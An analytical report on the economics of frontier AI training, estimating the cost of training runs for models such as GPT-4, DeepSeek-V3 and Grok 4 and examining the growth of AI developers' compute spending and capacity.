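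Clusters have recently grown almost fast enough to sustain the trend, but only if training runs keep getting longer. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Developers can also split a run between several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, or use more of their existing capacity. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. Using all of that capacity would raise training compute tenfold, but only once, and would take chips away from experiments and users.

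### From compute growth to spending growth

The same formula gives the growth in spending, but the result depends on whether "cost" means paying for the time the chips are used or buying them outright.

A developer that rents chips pays for chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. Training compute is chip-hours multiplied by speed and utilisation. If utilisation stays constant and hourly rents move in proportion to purchase prices, then

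growth in rental cost = compute growth / price-performance growth = 5 / 1.49 = 3.4x a year

Amortised cost, the part of the hardware's value that a run uses up, grows at the same rate if chips lose value at a steady pace. Dividing by speed per chip would be wrong because faster chips also cost more.

Acquisition cost is the number of chips multiplied by their price. Longer runs need fewer chips for the same compute, so their growth goes into the denominator as well:

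growth in acquisition cost = compute growth / (price-performance growth × run-length growth) = 5 / (1.49 × 1.4) = 2.4x a year

If a developer keeps its chips for four years and they lose value evenly, a three-month run uses up a sixteenth of their value and a six-month run uses up an eighth. Doubling the length of the run therefore doubles its amortised cost, even though the developer buys no more chips. Once runs stop getting longer, developers can no longer get more compute this way, and acquisition cost has to grow as fast as rental cost. The last column below shows this for a developer whose largest run initially uses $1 billion worth of chips.

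| Case | Training compute | Rental or amortised cost | Acquisition cost | Value of chips after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs lengthen 1.4x a year | 5x | 3.4x | 2.4x | $14 billion |
| Runs stop lengthening, compute stays on trend | 5x | 3.4x | 3.4x | $38 billion |
| Runs stop lengthening, hardware spending stays on trend | 3.6x | 2.4x | 2.4x | $14 billion |

A limit on run length therefore does not change how fast rental cost grows, as long as compute stays on trend. It does affect hardware purchases, because the developer must either spend nearly three times as much on hardware after three years or accept slower growth in compute.

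*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the first of these formulas, assumes that hardware improves by 1.4x a year, and gets 3.57x growth in compute investment. The calculation has no term for the length of training runs, so the result describes the cost of using chips rather than of buying them.

The uncertainty is considerable. Combining the intervals for compute (4x to 6x) and price-performance (1.36x to 1.66x), and treating their errors as unrelated, gives a range of about 2.6x to 4.1x a year for rental cost. Two of the assumptions could also fail:

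- **Number formats.** The 1.49x leaves out the gain in FLOP per dollar from switching to shorter numbers. If developers moved entirely from 16-bit to 8-bit training over three years and doubled their speed, they would gain another 1.26x a year, and rental cost would grow only 2.7x.
- **Rents.** Hourly prices rose in 2026 while chips on sale kept improving. A renter whose dollar buys no more computing than a year earlier has to spend 5x as much to get 5x the compute.

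### Testing the formula on older costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* can be used to test the formula, because it estimates costs from the chips and chip-hours used for individual models. Frontier training compute grew 4.2x a year from 2018. The available estimate of price-performance growth for that period is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.38x. The formula therefore predicts that costs grew 4.2 / 1.38, or about 3.0x a year. The paper estimated 2.4x, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Compounded over the eight years of the paper's data, the predicted cost growth is more than six times the estimated growth.

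**Lower-precision formats** are one likely cause. The 1.38x rate covers only 32-bit arithmetic, and the study notes that shorter formats would raise it. If all frontier developers had gained the average eightfold speed-up from 16-bit circuits over the eight years, price-performance would have grown by another 1.30x a year, for a combined 1.79x a year, and the predicted growth in cost would fall to 2.3x a year. This is an upper limit, because some developers were already using 16-bit numbers early in the period.

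Cheap in-house chips could also have lowered the measured trend. The study estimated that a chip from each of the first four versions of Google's TPU cost the company about $5,000, even though the fourth version was more than five times as fast as the first. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs grew 3.0x a year, as predicted. But this leaves only 22 of the 41 models, and excluding early, expensive TPU projects such as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero would steepen the trend whatever the chips cost.

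The **difference in samples** may matter just as much. The cost data run from late 2015 to 2023, while the 4.2x comes from models published between 2018 and 2024. Early game-playing systems make growth look slower in a trend that starts around 2016. If compute in the cost sample grew only 3.3x a year, the lowest of Epoch AI's estimates for recent frontier growth, the predicted growth in cost would be 2.4x a year.

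| Calculation or measurement | Growth in cost per year |
|---|---|
| Prediction, 4.2 / 1.38 | 3.0x |
| Prediction with utilisation rising 1.1x a year | 2.8x |
| Prediction with an eightfold gain from 16-bit formats | 2.3x |
| Prediction with compute growing 3.3x a year | 2.4x |
| Measured, all models | 2.4x (2.0x–2.9x) |
| Measured, without TPUs | 3.0x (2.4x–3.7x) |

Either the shorter formats or the different samples could explain the whole gap alone, so they can't both have had their full effect. The match for models trained without TPUs is also less convincing because those developers benefited from 16-bit formats too. Their costs should therefore have grown more slowly than 3.0x, unless their compute grew faster than 4.2x.

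The prediction about buying chips fits the same data less well. Amortised cost grew 2.4x a year and the study put growth in run length at 1.2x, so acquisition cost should have grown 2.0x. The study found 2.5x, and attributes the difference to using slightly different models in each analysis. Pilz and colleagues found slower growth, as the formula predicts, with the hardware cost of the leading clusters rising 1.9x a year between 2019 and 2025. If runs on those clusters lengthened 1.4x a year, their amortised cost would have grown about 2.7x, which is within the interval for the measured trend. Pilz and colleagues say lengthening runs are one reason cluster costs grew more slowly than training costs. They also point to rising staff costs, but the 2.4x covers only hardware and energy, so staff costs can't explain the difference.

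## What one training run costs

Published figures for the cost of training GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million. Most of the variation comes from different definitions of "cost". The most detailed estimates are in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University.

| Measure | What it covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | Value that the hardware lost during the final training run, plus electricity | $40 million |
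| Cloud rental price | Chip-hours of the final run at a cloud company's prices | $78 million |
| Acquisition cost | Buying all the hardware that the run used | $800 million |
| Full development cost | Experiments and the final run, plus research staff | $90 million for amortised hardware, before staff |

The rental figure comes from Stanford's annual AI Index report for 2024, as cited by the data graphics site Voronoi. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those based on amortisation across all the models they studied, and GPT-4 fits that pattern.

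The purchase price matters to a company that wants to own a cluster like GPT-4's, because it has to raise $800 million even though the cluster will be free for other work a few months later. The amortised cost is better for comparing how much hardware two models used up. OpenAI's own bill was probably closer to a rental price, since the company relied on Microsoft's cloud. According to Epoch AI, it owned no significant amount of AI hardware even in 2024.

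### How $800 million of hardware gives a $40 million run

Cottier and colleagues usually estimate acquisition cost from the price of a single chip. They multiply that price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network that connects the servers. A $10,000 chip therefore adds about $20,000 to the cost of a cluster.

For the amortised cost, Cottier and colleagues assume that old chips lose value as fast as new ones improve in price-performance, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year:

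value at start of run = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

A chip is worth 72% of its original price after one year and 52% after two. During the run it keeps losing value at a rate of 0.14 × ln 10, or 0.322 per year, so

amortised hardware cost ≈ value at start of run × 0.322 × length of run in years

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on Nvidia's A100, which came out in May 2020. Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for delivery, so they count the chips as available from August 2020. Training lasted roughly 95 days and ended around August 2022, so it began about 1.75 years after the chips became available.

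value at start of run = $800 million × 10^(−0.14 × 1.75) = $455 million

amortised hardware cost = $455 million × 0.322 × 95/365 = $38 million

Electricity averages 9% of the total cost across the models in the study. If GPT-4's share was similar, its training run cost about $42 million, close to the published figure of $40 million.

The result is only 5% of the purchase price, partly because the run lasted about three months and partly because the chips had lost 43% of their value before it began. The method doesn't charge that earlier loss to GPT-4. This makes sense if the chips were doing other work before then, or if the buyer got them later at a lower price. But if the buyer had paid the full $800 million just before training began, the same formula would give $67 million before electricity, which is not far below the rental estimate.

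The published version of the formula uses chip-hours:

amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at start × 0.322 × chip-hours / 8,760

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Outsiders can often work out chip-hours from a model's training compute when they know neither the number of chips nor the length of the run. The formula is a linear approximation, and slightly overstates the loss on long runs. For a run of a full year it gives 32%, while the exact figure is 28%.

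The energy cost of a training run is its chip-hours multiplied by the server power per chip and the electricity price. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPU servers draw 75% of their rated power on average, and add 10% to 25% for cooling and power distribution.

On average, AI chips make up 44% of the amortised cost. The rest of the server accounts for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. The estimates leave out the data centre building, its staff and maintenance, interest on loans, and the cost of acquiring training data.

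The cost estimates are not very sensitive to the rate of depreciation. Lowering the rate to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year reduced the estimates by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. When hardware depreciates faster, it loses a larger share of its value during the run but is worth less when the run begins, so the two effects partly cancel. Breakdowns also matter little. The developers of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, had one or two chip failures a week in a cluster of 384. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years, and Nvidia's warranty covers defects.

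Chip prices and chip-hours are much bigger sources of error. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, so GPT-4's amortised cost could be between $12 million and $160 million. Acquisition cost has a narrower range, from half to twice the estimate, because it doesn't depend on how long the run lasted.

### Checking the estimates against real bills

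Developers rarely publish both the hardware they used and what they paid. Cottier and colleagues could compare their estimates with reported costs in two cases.

| Model | Cost from developers' reports | Rental estimate | Amortised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | about $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |
| OPT-175B | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |

The training log for OPT-175B, a language model Meta built to replicate GPT-3, records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour. For BLOOM, Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the final run from the cost of the whole project, which was about $3 million. They assigned 37% of that to the final run because that run used 37% of the project's energy.

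The amortised estimates were too low by a factor of 1.5 for BLOOM and almost 3 for OPT-175B. Two small models from 2022 are not enough to correct the whole dataset, but they suggest that $40 million is more likely to be too low for GPT-4 than too high. The rental estimate was too high for one model and too low for the other. Cottier and colleagues based rental estimates on list prices for three-year commitments, because the quotes they got from cloud companies showed that large customers can negotiate well below the standard price.

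### Adding experiments and staff

A developer also pays for smaller test models, failed runs and evaluations. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, GPT-4's cost rises from $40 million for the final run to about $90 million in total.

There is little evidence for this multiplier. The smaller published versions of GPT-3 took at least 14% as much compute as the main run, so its multiplier is at least 1.14. OPT-175B's developers said the total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, the final run used 37% of the energy, which implies a multiplier of 2.7.

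More recent evidence points to larger multiples. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending at three companies, so the total was four to ten times the cost of those runs. But some of that research will benefit later models, so its cost shouldn't all be attributed to the models released that year.

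Staff costs are also large. Cottier and colleagues estimated that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%. They calculated staff costs from the number of people credited on each project, a guess at how much of their time it took, and typical pay. The median pay was $330,000 a year, including shares in the company.

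Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, probably because Google credited 941 people and used its own cheap chips. OpenAI credited 284 people for GPT-4 and 25 for GPT-3, but hardware spending grew so much between the two models that the staff share barely changed.

If hardware made up 47% to 64% of GPT-4's development cost, the total was roughly $140 million to $190 million. That fits what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train: "It's more than that" (quoted in Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*). He did not say which costs he was counting, so his answer doesn't rule out the $40 million estimate for the final run.

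### How fast the cost of a run has grown

Cottier and colleagues estimate that amortised cost grew 2.4x a year (2.0x to 2.9x). Costs based on rental prices grew at almost the same rate, 2.5x, for the 36 models with enough data, even though they are much higher for individual models. An error that doubled every estimate would not change the growth rate.

The 3.0x rate for models trained without Google's TPUs excludes the least certain prices in the data. Google doesn't sell TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues took the geometric mean of a low estimate of what a chip costs to make and a high estimate based on the price of comparable GPUs. For the fourth version of the TPU, the two estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100, which gave a mean of about $5,200. The true cost to Google could be less than half or more than twice that.

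The first version of *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which covered 45 models, also found growth of 2.4x a year. Older work gave less consistent results. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found growth of 3.1x a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, but only 1.6x (0.2 orders of magnitude) for the large-scale systems among them, with an interval from 1.3x to 2.5x.

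Epoch AI has since extended its list of amortised costs to 2025. The table shows the costs of some of the largest runs in 2023 dollars. The cost per unit of compute is calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Cost per 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | $6,500 |
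| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | $3 million | $1,200 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | $1,900 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | $600 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | $1,300 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | $1,000 |

PaLM and Gemini look cheap for their size because Google trained them on TPUs. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost of a given amount of compute fell 6.5-fold (1.4x a year), while the cost of the training run grew 250-fold (2.9x a year).

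The highest cost on the list rose only from $40 million to $50 million in the 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, then increased tenfold in the next 12 months.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

In December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scored about as well as leading closed models on many benchmarks. DeepSeek (2024) put its training cost at $5.576 million. The number spread widely and alarmed investors, who wondered why American companies were spending so much more.

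DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the total hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages of text | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This is a rental price for the final run, so the comparable figure for GPT-4 is $78 million. DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of developing the R1 reasoning models, whose outputs DeepSeek used in post-training.

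The reported chip-hours are believable. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so pretraining ran at about 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak, well within the normal range. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas and got 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported total. It estimated the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price for computing.

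Critics objected to using the figure as the price of building such a model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimated that pretraining experiments had probably taken two to four times as much compute as the reported run. It put DeepSeek's annual operating cost closer to $500 million. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and they put its total server spending at about $1.6 billion.

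The $1.6 billion figure is also a poor measure of what DeepSeek-V3 cost, because DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, and the two companies use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. The run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the total. Those chips would have cost around $60 million at $30,000 each, the price Interconnects gives for an H100, or around $120 million with servers and networking at Cottier and colleagues' ratios.

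DeepSeek-V3 may have cost roughly $30 million to $40 million to develop, excluding R1. That total includes the final run, experiments and staff. Experiments at two to four times the reported compute would add $11 million to $22 million, and Interconnects estimates that the 139 technical authors could easily cost more than $10 million a year. The comparable total for GPT-4 was $140 million to $190 million. DeepSeek-V3 still looks several times cheaper on this basis, but the gap is much smaller than the one between $5.6 million and "more than" $100 million.

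A comparison of GPU-hours makes a stronger case for DeepSeek-V3. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used, on a similar amount of text. Both totals cover training only, and neither depends on a rental price. Most of the difference comes from the design of the models. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, so training it on a similar amount of text takes about 11 times as much arithmetic.

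DeepSeek later gave an even lower figure of $294,000 for R1. According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, DeepSeek said it trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 H800s. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $82,000, so the $294,000 presumably includes other stages. It can't include the training of DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 builds on, which cost 19 times as much.

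DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train and near the frontier in capability, but Epoch AI's cost list includes 13 earlier models with more training compute. It therefore wouldn't qualify for a trend based on the ten largest models, and its low cost doesn't show that frontier runs are getting cheaper.

Reaching a given level of capability quickly gets cheaper, but the largest runs get more expensive because developers use more compute as well as better methods. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year. At that rate, matching GPT-4 at the end of 2024 would have taken about a twelfth of the compute used to train it. DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth and was a better model than GPT-4, an impressive result that is consistent with the trend.

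Denain and Wu explain that followers also have an advantage because they can learn from publications and rumours which ideas work, train on the outputs of leading models, and skip many failed experiments. If that explains much of DeepSeek's low cost, its success depended partly on other companies' spending at the frontier. DeepSeek's success might still make that spending less attractive, because a company that pays for an expensive run can't expect to stay ahead for long.

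The most direct evidence is that Grok 4, which xAI released less than seven months after DeepSeek-V3, took about 150 times as much compute to train.

### Grok 4 and the gap in the record since

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It got the same cost whether it multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour or added the cost of electricity to the loss in value of purchased chips. The run used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.

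The agreement between the two methods does little to reduce the main uncertainty, because both start from the same estimate of chip-hours. Epoch AI inferred that estimate from what it knew about Grok 3 and from xAI's vague public statements about how much it had scaled up. The estimate also implies that the chips reached 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is unusually high, though xAI may have done part of the training with 8-bit numbers. If it used 16-bit numbers throughout and reached 40%, the same 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 350 million chip-hours and cost around $700 million.

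Comparing Grok 4 with GPT-4 is also difficult because rental estimates were about double the amortised ones for earlier models, but the two coincide for Grok 4. The amortised cost rose from $40 million to $490 million, or about 3.0x a year, while the rental cost rose from $78 million to $490 million, or 2.2x a year.

Epoch AI currently publishes two growth rates for training costs. The page with its cost list still gives 2.4x a year, while its dashboard gives 3.5x without a method or an interval. The higher rate almost matches the 3.4x implied by the growth in compute for language models since 2020, so it may refer to those models. The amortised costs of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4 suggest a rate close to 3x, but that is based on only three models.

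Newer estimates are scarce. In September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and in July 2026 put the record at about ten times GPT-4's cost.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) no longer lists a section on training costs in its chapter on research and development. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models, all of which are needed to estimate costs. Outside estimates of the resources used can differ by a factor of two even for Grok 4, the best-documented recent run. The report puts Grok 4's carbon emissions at about 73,000 tons, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of 154,000.

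Company executives sometimes give much higher costs. Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, said that training a frontier model now costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. He gave no breakdown, and Cisco sells networking equipment for AI data centres. If the cost of a final training run had grown 3.5x a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about $1.9 billion by August 2026. Patel's range is therefore high for a final run, but would be plausible for full development or for buying the hardware.

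### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's training cost of $40 million and applied growth of 2.4x a year for 3.8 years, which gives $1.1 billion.

Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million to $500 million, more than the roughly $300 million that the projection implies for July 2025. At a growth rate of 2.4x a year from Grok 4, the record cost would have passed $1 billion in spring 2026. At 3.5x a year, it would have passed $1 billion around the end of January 2026.

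No public estimate has confirmed such a run, with less than a month of the forecast period left. Growth may have slowed after Grok 4, or developers may just have stopped releasing the information needed to identify one. A $1 billion run would certainly be affordable, since Anthropic alone spent about ten times that on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

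Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to rise much sooner. In April 2024 he said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and up to $10 billion within the following two years. In another statement, quoted by Creative Strategies, he put the current cost at $100 million and said some models in training were "more like $1 billion".

The available estimates don't support the claim about 2024, at least for final runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all such runs that year, including GPT-4.5's. Anthropic's own models seem to have cost less than $1 billion too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used to train Claude Opus 4, released three months later, implies a cost of about $150 million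 if each operation cost the same as for Grok 4.

Amodei could still have been right if he meant the purchase price of the hardware. GPT-4's hardware had already cost about $800 million, so a billion-dollar cluster would have been unremarkable in 2024. He may also have known of a run that never led to a released model. His $10 billion figure is harder to reconcile with the cost of a final run, since it is about as much as Anthropic's entire computing bill for a recent quarter. It is much more plausible as a hardware price. Cottier and colleagues found that acquisition cost grew 2.5x a year, and at that rate the cluster for the largest run would have gone from GPT-4's $800 million to $10 billion by the end of 2025.

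## A developer's whole compute budget

Frontier developers spend most of their compute budgets on things other than the final training runs of released models, such as experiments, models that are never released and answering users' queries. This other spending has grown so large that the cost of a final training run is a poor estimate of what a company must spend to produce a frontier model.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

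OpenAI rented almost all its computing in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly the whole budget. Documents it gave investors that September put the year's spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a bill that OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed the bill was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI adds the two to get $5 billion of research and development compute.

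| Use | Spending in 2024 | Share of compute budget |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other R&D compute | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Total | $6.8 billion | |

Most of Denain and Wu's $0.5 billion estimate for final runs is for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about that model's training cluster, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, than about how many FLOP the training used. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million.

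The other models were much cheaper to train. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $14 million to $70 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour. For the o-series reasoning models, it assumed that the extra training took 1% to 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on.

The budget figures are less reliable than published accounts because they include a projection for the last quarter of the year. They do fit what else was known about OpenAI, which had about $3.7 billion in revenue and large losses. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave it a plausible gross margin of about 50%. The two-year assumption matters somewhat more. If OpenAI spread its research bill over three years, R&D compute was $6 billion, and final runs made up 8% of it instead of 10%. If the $1 billion was the full bill, R&D compute was $4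 billion, and final runs made up 13%.

### Ten times the final runs

On these figures, OpenAI's R&D compute cost about ten times as much as its final runs, above the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues assumed. The 2024 ratio would fall to about 4 only if GPT-4.5's cluster size, run length and hourly price were all at the top of Epoch AI's ranges, and the run therefore cost $1.2 billion.

Part of the gap exists because some of a year's research is for later, more expensive models. Suppose all $4.5 billion of OpenAI's other R&D compute went to models whose final runs came a year later and cost three times as much, or $1.5 billion. Development would then have taken (4.5 + 1.5) / 1.5 = 4 times the compute of the final runs, the top of the old range. That is probably still too low, since those models would have needed further experiments in 2025.

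Some of the remaining money buys "derisking runs", smaller runs that test a design before the developer commits to the full-scale run. Some goes to large models that users never see. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, on 32,000 H100s and never released it.

Much of the rest pays for trying out ideas, most of which don't make it into a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes research compute and research labour as inputs that depend on each other, because researchers without computing can't find out which of their ideas work. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

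software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, while doubling compute alone raises it by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. The exponents are assumptions, but whatever their exact values, each extra dollar of research compute becomes more valuable when AI agents do more of the research work and make labour more plentiful. A developer then has good reason to increase its research budget even if its final runs stay the same size.

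### How fast budgets have grown

OpenAI's compute costs rose to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to reports used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The documentation attributes about $8 billion of that to R&D, which leaves about $8.3 billion for inference.

| OpenAI's compute spending | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | $5.0 billion | about $8 billion | 1.6x |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | about $8.3 billion | 4.6x |
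| Total | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4x |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That would be three times the 2025 total.

Anthropic started from a much smaller base. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from press reports about its cloud spending. The 2026 figures come from its filings for a stock market listing and cover "compute and infrastructure", which may be a broader category.

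| Period | Anthropic's spending | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | $0.43 billion |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $6.8 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $8.9 billion | $18 billion |
| July to September 2026 | nearly $10 billion | nearly $40 billion |

Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year, compared with 3x at OpenAI, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic's filings show similar growth over a shorter period, with spending in the first half of 2026 at 3.8 times the $2.3 billion of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

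Anthropic's computing capacity probably grew more slowly than its bill in the third quarter, when it spent more than in the first half of the year. About half of the quarter's total, $5.0 billion, went on compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic said in its filing that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, but didn't give the difference (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the premium were 50%, the $5.0 billion would have bought as much compute as $3.3 billion spent under the multi-year contracts.

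SpaceX's recent deals suggest that the premium can be larger than that. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That is $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with the $1.30 to $1.60 that surveys in August 2025 found for long contracts. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, which has about the same capacity, and for part of Colossus 2. It therefore pays less than $6.10 per H100-equivalent per hour, but outsiders can't calculate the exact price without knowing how much of Colossus 2 is included.

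Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If it does, its spending could grow more slowly for a while without its computing slowing down.

### Where Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai spend their money

Compute is the largest expense at all three companies for which Epoch AI could assemble a breakdown. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The table shows each expense in millions of dollars, with its share of total expenses in brackets.

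| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | – | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

R&D takes a fairly similar share of expenses at Anthropic and MiniMax, and a somewhat larger one at Z.ai. The share spent on inference varies far more because it depends on how many people use the models. Anthropic spent about $1.50 on R&D compute for every dollar of inference, MiniMax almost $4 and Z.ai about $20. A developer with few customers therefore looks more research-intensive, even when its research budget is small. Z.ai's annualized spending on R&D compute was about $370 million, an eleventh of Anthropic's.

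The Anthropic column is the least certain. It uses projections the company made in December 2025, before its accounts for the year were final. Epoch AI also estimated the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40%, assuming that compute was the entire cost of serving customers.

### Estimating capacity

Spending data are patchy, and a dollar buys different amounts of computing at different companies. Epoch AI therefore also estimates capacity, the number of H100-equivalents that each developer can use for research, training and inference. It converts other chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The estimates rely on different evidence for each company.

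**Power figures** are the main evidence for OpenAI's compute. The company disclosed a data-centre capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 H100s. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but is as fast as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had both, and Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.74 million H100-equivalents in total, or about 890 per megawatt. Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that the disclosed power includes cooling and other overheads, which would mean fewer chips.

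OpenAI's **spending** provides a check on the estimates from power. Epoch AI estimated how fast OpenAI was spending on compute at the end of each year and divided that by a typical price per chip-hour. This gave 506,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024, compared with 384,000 from power, and 1.64 million for the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew 3.2x during 2025 by the spending method and 4.5x by the power method. Both are faster than the 2.4x growth in its compute bill, partly because newer chips were cheaper for their speed and partly because a full year's bill lags behind capacity at the year's end.

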